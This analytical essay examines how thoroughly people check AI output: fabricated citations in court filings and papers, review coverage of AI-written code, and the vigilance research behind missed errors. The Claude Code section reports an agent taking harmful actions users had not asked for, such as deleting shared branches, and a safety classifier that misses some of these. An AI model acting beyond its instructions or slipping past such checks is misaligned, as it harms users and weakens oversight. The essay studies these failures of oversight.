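Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through their 2,530 flags, which is far more than a minute per flag. Someone who finds the paper can stop, but someone who finds nothing has to consider whether the source is an old report or a book that no database lists. Authors have an easier task than auditors because they can remove any source they can't find quickly.

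Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, a small share had no match because of formatting errors and unlisted sources. This share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers count only the rise and don't judge individual references, which avoids much of the false-alarm problem. By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. It was 0.27% in a sample of published biomedical papers.

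Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the collections they studied gained about 147,000 fake references in 2025. The estimate would be too high if something other than AI also made references harder to match. But unmatched references increased more in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI, which supports the view that AI caused the increase.

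Other audits also find growth in fake references, though their definitions differ. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the share of papers with fake references at a group of language-technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) puts the share at up to 6% of papers at some 2025 conferences, but notes that nobody can prove an AI system produced a given reference.

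### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can also point to a real source that does not support the sentence. This error takes much longer to find because someone has to read the source. If reading the relevant part of a court decision takes 15 minutes, a brief with 20 citations needs five hours of checking, compared with 20 minutes to check that the sources exist. With the same invented figures as before, checking for this error is worth a lawyer's time only if more than 15% of the citations misuse their source. Courts probably notice it less often than fake cases, which would raise the threshold further. The time required is therefore a far better explanation for skipping this check than for not checking that the sources exist.

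LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from the court cases. Fake cases made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. These shares probably understate the misuse of real cases, since a simple search is enough to expose a fake one. In science, Zhao and colleagues think real references that do not support the claim are more common than fake ones and harder to detect, but they did not measure them.

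This matters more as AI systems improve. An analysis that has not yet been peer reviewed found that the newest models almost never cite academic sources that do not exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Charlotin's count could therefore keep falling while lawyers go on filing briefs that misdescribe real cases. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the fall in cases and a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond invented material.

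### The missing denominator

Charlotin's 2,334 cases show that fake citations reach judges, but not how often. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives three reasons the list is incomplete: people probably fail to spot many fakes, judges do not mention all the ones they know about, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are rarely in searchable databases.

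There have been fewer than 5,000 cases with invented material if the list contains half of them, and more than 230,000 if it contains one in a hundred. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". They may be a small share of all court filings, but his list can't show whether they are.

Researchers could better estimate how common invented citations are by taking a random sample of filings and looking up every citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing AI output with court records, which could make the lookups cheaper.

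The audits of scientific papers count all the references in finished papers, but measuring how well authors check requires the number of fake references in their drafts. Suppose language models supplied 3% of the references on arXiv and 14% of those were fake, the lowest rate in the test by Xu and colleagues. About 0.42% of references would then have been fake in the drafts, and since 0.39% were still fake in the finished papers, authors would have removed almost none. If models supplied 10% of the references, 1.4% would have been fake in the drafts, and authors would have removed more than 70% of them. The audits are therefore consistent with either careless or fairly careful checking.

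Later checks are easier to measure because researchers can see what authors submitted. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of fake references pass moderation. Moderators do not systematically audit references, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting papers for other faults.

The researchers also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fake references survived. Some of the surviving references may be to real works that no database lists, which editors had no reason to remove. Authors may also have cut some fake references while revising for other reasons. By this estimate, journals stop about 15% of the fake references they receive, although a quick search would expose most of them.

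### Why people skip a one-minute check

The time that checking takes better explains why reviewers skip it than why authors and lawyers do. Xu and colleagues put a typical reference list at 30 to 50 entries, so a full check could take a reviewer up to 50 minutes per paper. Conference reviewers are volunteers and lose little if a fake reference gets through. An author has to check only the references that came from an AI system, and the author's name is on the paper.

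There is less evidence that delegation to junior colleagues explains invented citations. In the Louisiana case, the clerk caught the fake quotations and the lawyer failed to act properly on them. Zhao and colleagues found that fake references were much more common in papers by single authors and small teams, which have fewer people to delegate to. Small teams may also be less experienced, so this does not rule out delegation as a cause in some papers. Delegation also cannot explain most of the US court cases, because the people who filed the citations were representing themselves.

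Weak penalties probably play a part. LawDistrict counts more than $1.15 million in recorded fines, or roughly $1,000 for each US case from 2025 and the first half of 2026. NeurIPS treats fake references as grounds for rejecting a paper, but its board responded to GPTZero's list by saying that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Still, if courts notice one fake case in ten, a $1,000 fine is enough to justify a $5 search when more than 5% of citations are fake. Weak penalties would therefore explain a lawyer's failure to check only if the lawyer thought fakes were rarer than that or almost never noticed.

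The evidence fits mistaken trust better. The Louisiana lawyer said he had believed Claude's output was accurate, although his clerk had just found fabrications in it. A lawyer facing punishment has a reason to say this, and Judge Castel found "conscious avoidance" in the *Mata* case, which suggests that those lawyers preferred not to know. But in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whose participants faced no fines, trust was the strongest predictor of whether people checked.

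Some tools search a collection of legal documents before answering, which encourages users to think the answers have already been checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Habit probably explains much of the rest. Long before chatbots, researchers were copying references from other papers without reading the originals. Pasting an entry from an academic database without checking it was usually safe, because the paper existed. Doing the same with a chatbot's entry is much less safe, and the entry looks no different. Publicity has not been enough to break the habit. After the *Mata* case in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but courts have since issued more than 2,000 similar decisions.

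## How much AI-written code people review

Software teams keep better records of their checks than courts or conferences do. Most share code through a site such as GitHub, which logs who reviewed each change and what they wrote about it. Researchers can use these logs to estimate how much AI-written code a person looked at before the team accepted it.

### What a review leaves on record

A programmer, or an AI system working for one, changes a program by editing a copy of the code and opening a pull request. The request lists every line the change adds or removes, usually with a short description. Automated tests then typically run. A colleague can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or press a button to approve, and someone with permission merges the change. Many teams also use AI review tools that post comments. Some teams require a colleague's approval, while others let people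 merge their own work.

The site records approvals and comments, but not reading. Someone who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong may leave the same silent approval as someone who never read it. A written comment is better evidence that the reviewer examined the code, though a comment like "thanks" doesn't show this. The logs therefore give a fair idea of how often someone looked at the code, but only a rough idea of how often they looked properly. The measured rate of review also depends heavily on whether researchers count a silent approval as a review.

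### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed record comes from a company that sells customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

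The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without a written comment stayed at roughly half. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

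The percentages don't show how much reviewing people still did. The table below compares a baseline of 100 pull requests from before the surge with the 310 that the company produced in the same amount of time by April 2026. It assumes that the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, which is only approximately true.

| What human reviewers did | Before (of 100) | April 2026 (of 310) |
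|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing on record | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about the same number on average. In individual reviewers' records, He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra code therefore got a silent approval or no human review, and the number of pull requests without a human review rose about ninefold.

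Reviewers would have had to do much more work to keep commenting on 39% of pull requests. They would have needed to comment on 121 of the 310 instead of 65, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The people who did review carefully became a bottleneck. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across the company recovered sooner because a growing share of pull requests skipped this review. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI tools approve some changes automatically. Human review therefore fell partly because the company decided that some changes did not need it, and some of those may have been safe to exempt.

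Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection. However, the company decided which pull requests got the label, and the AI-written ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Still, the comparison suggests that coverage fell mainly because there was too much code to review, whereas misplaced trust seems to explain many fake citations.

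This is a single, unusually enthusiastic company. Its target may also have encouraged people to rush reviews, since a merged pull request counted the same whether or not anyone had read it.

### Public projects

The best-known figure on unreviewed AI code comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which studied 33,596 pull requests that AI coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Agents are AI systems that can plan and carry out a change with little supervision. Users award stars, so star counts are a rough sign of a project's popularity.

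No review was recorded for 61.4% of these pull requests. Only AI tools reviewed another 22.7%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

To tell whether this is a failure to check AI-written code, we need a comparison with code that people wrote. Some of the projects in Duma and colleagues' sample had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, and the researchers compared the two within those projects.

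| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of both the AI-written pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and the human-written ones (1,718 of 5,574). The AI-written pull requests were slightly more likely to have some kind of review, because AI tools reviewed more of them. Among pull requests with a recorded review, people took part in reviewing about 42% of the AI-written ones and 47% of the human-written ones.

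Most of the 61.4% therefore comes from the other projects in the sample. Subtracting the 9,616 pull requests from the full set leaves 23,980, of which 74.4% had no recorded review and 10.2% had a human reviewer. Some of these projects may have had a single developer and nobody else to review the code, but Duma and colleagues do not report why the projects differ.

Much of the gap between the code people could review and the code they do review probably predates AI. Programmers in the same projects left no recorded comment on more than two-thirds of the code other people wrote. But those pull requests may date from a time when AI review tools were already common, so they can't establish how much people reviewed before AI. The company's records are better evidence because they cover a period when almost no pull requests were AI-written. Human reviewers commented on only about 39% of pull requests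 in that period.

### What the public records leave out

Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, because they can't tell a silent approval from no review in their data. By that standard, 61% of the company's early pull requests would have had no human review, although colleagues had approved most of them. So the 30% in public projects is better compared with the company's 39% and 21% than with its 89% and 68%.

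People may also check code without leaving a trace on the site. They can discuss it in a chat or go over it in person with whoever wrote it. A developer who launches an agent may read its code closely before opening the pull request, or run the program to see that it works. Any of these would make the true rate of checking higher than the recorded rate.

Comment counts can overstate how much AI-written code people review. In the shared projects, about 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or after seeing only that a test failed.

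Excluding these instructions and other messages to automated tools, people wrote 4,164 comments on the 9,616 AI-written pull requests, or 0.43 each, and 4,128 on the 5,574 human-written ones, or 0.74 each. People were equally likely to take part in reviewing both kinds, but they wrote about 40% fewer comments per pull request on the AI-written code. These counts include brief comments such as "looks good to me". Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so part of the difference may not be due to who wrote the code.

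Reviewing looks even rarer in studies that count only exchanges between people and agents. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged AI-written pull requests by hand and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. Reviewers had visibly intervened on 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but on only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. People who use Codex might settle problems with the agent before they open a pull request, in which case the public record would miss most of their checking. A good change also needs no revision, so the rate of visible intervention is a poor measure of whether anyone read the code.

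Who merges a pull request is another imperfect clue to whether anyone reviewed it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the person or account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged AI-written cases and 57.6% of merged human-written ones. Authors often merge their own work after a colleague approves it, so these figures don't show how many changes went in without review.

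### Is coverage rising or falling?

Human review became less common in the company's records but more common in records from public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full history of 2,860 public projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an AI-written pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

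Developers may have merged the first agents' work on impulse and become more careful with experience. But Agarwal and colleagues count a person who comments on their own pull request as a human reviewer, while He and colleagues count only other people. The difference matters a great deal for AI-written code, because the person who launched the agent is usually the first to read it. The next table gives the average share of each project's pull requests over the whole period. Its rates of unreviewed pull requests are higher than 12% and 14% because the averages include the early months and give small projects the same weight as large ones.

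| Who reviewed it | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether AI-written pull requests are reviewed more or less often than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author, and that both choices are defensible. If the author is the person who launched the agent, someone else reviewed 25.4% of the AI-written pull requests and 48.0% of the human-written ones. If the author is the agent, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for AI-written pull requests rises to 65.5%.

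The person who launched the agent is probably somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer. Because they did not write the code, they can notice slips that its writer would overlook. But if they misunderstood what the program should do when they wrote the instructions, they are likely to approve code that does the wrong thing. A colleague would be more likely to catch that kind of error.

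More pull requests can have a reviewer even while each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with the finding in *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) that individual reviewers approved more AI-written pull requests and commented less as they gained experience.

Developers in public projects also seem to choose which AI-written changes to review. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, people skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests, 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written code, they skipped 8% to 14% of each type. If people are right about which changes are risky, they review a larger share of the faulty ones than the average suggests. But the skipped changes to tests are a concern, because teams rely on tests to catch errors in other code.

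### Did less review let more errors through?

An engineer at the company that He and colleagues studied could reasonably reply that nothing seems to have gone wrong. If human review had been stopping many errors, repairs should have increased as review declined. The researchers looked for such an increase in two ways.

They first counted reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI tools. The researchers then checked how often developers opened a bug fix in the same project soon after merging a pull request. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to do this within a week of merging an AI-written pull request than after merging another. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem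 to have been busier overall. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from chance, and the result was similar over two weeks.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is much weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, partly because the share of reverts stayed flat while the number of pull requests rose, so the number of reverts rose too. At the usage levels of April 2026, the researchers estimate that AI increased reverts per developer 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of faults they run into, even if the company also shipped more working code.

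Teams also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for new errors in AI-written code or old errors that nobody had had time to fix. AI tools also give pull requests more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count and may account for some of the rise.

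Even if reviewers caught fewer faults than before, the revert rate would barely change unless human review had been very effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pull requests are faulty and that reviewers used to stop a fifth of those. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 50 would be faulty and 40 would get through. If reviewers now stop only 15% of the faulty ones, 42 or 43 get through. If the team notices and reverts a quarter of these, reverts rise from 1.0% of all pull requests to about 1.1%, which would be hard to see in monthly data. But the company now produces 3,100 pull requests for every 1,000 it produced before, so the number of faulty ones that get through rises from 40 to about 132.

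The share of reverts stayed flat. If review had stopped 80% of faults before and only 40% afterwards, three times as many faults per 1,000 pull requests would have got through, and that share should have roughly tripled. So either human review was not stopping most faults to begin with, or something made up for its decline. The AI review tools may have caught some of the errors that people used to catch, or the AI systems may have written better code than people did. He and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

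Both measures also depend on someone noticing the fault. People notice a crash quickly, but a security hole, a slightly wrong total in a report or code that will be hard to change next year may go unnoticed for months. Most of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended. When fewer people read the code, they are also less likely to find such faults after the merge, so the measures could stay flat partly because people were looking less.

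The check on follow-up fixes counts only fixes by the same author, in the same project, within two weeks, so it also misses faults that a colleague repairs or that a customer reports a month later. It is very noisy, because developers opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all pull requests, whether or not the two were related.

Most importantly, neither measure compares code that people reviewed with code that they didn't. The check on follow-up fixes compares AI-written pull requests with others, but people reviewed both kinds about equally often. Comparing later faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes would be a better test, especially if a company chose at random which changes got human review. He and colleagues had no records of defects or outages, so they could not have done this even for ordinary changes.

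### What developers say about their own reviewing

Most developers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and asked them the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Asked to compare the two directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written code less.

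| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block a change until a doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky parts | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have thought through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

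Many respondents explained these standards by saying that AI-written code can look convincing and still be wrong, that AI systems miss how the rest of a project works, or that nobody can explain why the code is written as it is. Several distrusted AI-written tests, which can share the mistakes of the code they test.

Most developers say they demand more evidence for AI-written code, yet in the records much of it is merged without a human comment. One explanation is that people describe what they think they ought to do. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues showed how far people's accounts of their checking can differ from recordings of it. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they collected stated judgments and did not observe behaviour.

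The survey's design probably widened the contrast too. Respondents answered questions about both kinds of code side by side, which encourages different answers. In one question, the researchers asked what makes AI-written pull requests harder to approve, which presumes that they are harder. They also found many respondents among people who had posted review comments on GitHub, so people who rarely review anything were less likely to take part.

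The survey answers and the company's records can both be accurate, because the answers describe what people do once they are reviewing a pull request, while the records mainly show how many pull requests get a reviewer. A developer could carefully examine three AI-written changes a month and approve thirty more without comment. The records also partly support the developers' account, since AI-written pull requests at the company drew slightly more comments than others and took longer to get through review.

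Stricter reviewing may be one reason that so much AI-written code goes unreviewed, since running code or rewriting part of it can take an hour, while trusting a colleague takes no time. Respondents gave higher priority to running the code themselves, checking its tests and reading the code around it when the code was AI-written than when it was human-written. They were also about twice as likely to say they rewrite part of the logic to check it (20.5% against 11.1%). More than half said they sometimes simply trust the author's reasoning when the code is human-written, but only 15.0% said they would trust an AI system's output if the tests passed.

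The survey did not measure how long reviews take, so the size of this effect is unknown. But if a careful review of AI-written code takes twice as long, a reviewer can do only half as many in the same hours. A company where each reviewer already has twice as many pull requests would struggle to review every AI-written change carefully without adding reviewers or making fewer changes.

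## Approving actions and drafts one after another

Code review records can't show whether someone who approved a change without comment had read it. Researchers can learn more by giving people something they should reject and counting how many approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The decision it tests is much smaller than a code review, but some people make it dozens or hundreds of times a day.

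### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Most commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but some can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before each command and waits for an answer, so the user can check every command. But the prompt stops a dangerous command only if the user reads it and recognises the danger.

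A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the words on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

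Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each command may run. It blocked 937 (89%), and its success rate did not depend on session length.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
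| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, possibly because the commands it missed were also harder for a person to recognise as dangerous.

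The study can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it but missed the danger. If testers who read the command recognised the danger nine times in ten, then about 15% of testers read it. Some testers may also have recognised the danger and clicked "approve" anyway, because the test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

### How much the experiment shows

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, the classifier replaced the prompts by default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It also has a commercial interest in longer, uninterrupted sessions. The company does not report which commands it used, how many testers saw one late in a session, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. The overall refusal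 rate is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so the figure for long sessions may come from a fairly small group.

The testers' situation could have made the measured refusal rate of 13.6% much too high or much too low. They were not working on their own projects, so an accident would not have harmed their own work, and they had little reason to read carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Every tester also met a dangerous command within a single session, while an ordinary user may go much longer without seeing one. Still, the true rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for the prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

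The classifier probably does less well in real use than its 89% suggests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the same system, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In one of Anthropic's examples of such an action, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code, and Claude tries to delete the shared ones too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

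A user who reads the prompt has an advantage over the classifier here, because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment therefore shows only that the classifier does better than people who approve prompts without reading them.

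### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the experiment, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were safe. The company's earlier figure was 93%, but approval rates can't show whether the increase came from Claude proposing fewer bad commands or from users reading them less carefully.

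Users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and users are likely to have opinions about how to do it, so some rejections will be requests for a different approach. Refusing a command, however, holds up a task already under way. The contrast suggests that people still examine AI output when they expect to want changes.

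Under the cost rule, reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause $500 of damage, and that a user who reads a command for 20 seconds recognises the danger 90% of the time. Reading saves an average of 45 cents per prompt and, at $60 an hour, costs 33 cents of the user's time. If only one command in 2,000 is dangerous, reading saves less than 23 cents, so the user should stop reading. But as with the price quotes, users who have never seen a very expensive accident are likely to underestimate the loss.

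Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. So the prompts could in principle cover every action, but in practice they cover fewer because users find them tedious.

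Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, the sample contains only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

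### Attention declines over time

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how attention declines during long, monotonous tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Volunteers watched it, typically for two hours, and reported each double step.

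The volunteers missed more double steps as time went on, and the decline in their performance was clear after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. It reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

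Researchers still disagree about the cause. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, distinguishes two reasons why a person might miss a signal. Their *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from everything else, may fall, or their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before reporting a signal, may rise. Studies have found each of these changes, and some psychologists argue that people often just stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will cover every case.

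An analysis of 30 published studies supports the idea that people start a task by overestimating how often signals will occur, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. This explanation fits the permission prompts well. The testers may have expected some commands to be bad at first, and changed their minds after 50 harmless ones. If so, part of the fall from 17% to 5% came from learning, and even a tester who wasn't tired would have made the same mistake.

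The decline also seems to be steeper when the thing people are looking for is rare. In a 1960s experiment, people watched rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disc. As the session went on, people became more reluctant to report one, especially when larger discs were rare, but their ability to tell the discs apart did not decline.

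Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. But a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, and a tired user can take a break first. Research on searches without a time limit is therefore a better guide to approvals than these experiments.

### People miss what they rarely see

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment, similar to X-ray luggage screening, in which people looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

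A reviewer who is trying to be right has a reason to behave this way. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed fault. Suppose that what the reviewer sees is r times as likely if the item is faulty as if it is fine. Reporting a fault is worthwhile when

r > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

When a miss is as bad as a false alarm and half of the items are faulty, any evidence that favours a fault is enough to reject an item. The ratio r, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound, only has to exceed 1. When 1% are faulty, r has to exceed 99. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is back to 1. Someone approving commands that could destroy a company's data should therefore remain suspicious even when dangerous ones are rare. People seem to respond strongly to rarity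 even when misses are serious.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses of rare targets happened because people had got used to answering "no" quickly and did so even when they had noticed the target. People who could correct their last answer caught these mistakes. In another experiment, with a simple search among letters, the effect disappeared when people chose between four answers instead of two.

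An "undo" button probably wouldn't solve most of the problem, because hasty answers don't seem to be the whole explanation. Researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in many other tasks, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as difficult to reduce. An undo button would also be little help with a command that does its damage immediately.

The most systematic evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which about half of the displays contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. People were much more reluctant to report rare targets, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but no less able to tell them apart from other objects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ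 reliably from novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies tended to find the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

The effect was larger when people learned after each display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that after a long run of messages confirming "nothing there", people learn not to expect a target. People may learn something similar from permission prompts, since after almost every approval the work continues and nothing visibly goes wrong. Without feedback, the effect reverses in some tasks where people sort items into categories, and they start to count borderline items as targets when real ones become rare.

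Mind wandering may link the low-prevalence effect to the decline of attention over time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, people examine items less thoroughly when targets are rare, as well as missing more of the targets, because someone whose mind is elsewhere doesn't examine the item at all.

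### Radiologists at work

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about a missed tool, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested professionals at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without cancer into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at a large hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, up from the usual 0.3%.

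The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the images contained enough evidence for a radiologist to find every one.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and their decisions had no effect on patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should care more about patients who seem real. That is reasonable, but the radiologists in the laboratory also didn't face the interruptions and workload of an ordinary day.

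The radiologists stopped 70% of errors, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The radiologists examined images for a living, while a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else. Professional habits can evidently keep checking thorough, but people may still catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### As AI errors become rarer

If an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers go longer without seeing one. They have more reason to expect that the next item is fine, and more time for their minds to wander, so they catch a smaller share of the errors. The number of errors they miss can still fall, as it does when the results from Wolfe and colleagues are applied to 1,000 displays.

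| Displays with a target | Targets per 1,000 displays | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of targets falls by a factor of 50, but the number of misses falls by a factor of only about 12, because people catch a smaller share of the targets. This cancels part of the benefit of having fewer errors.

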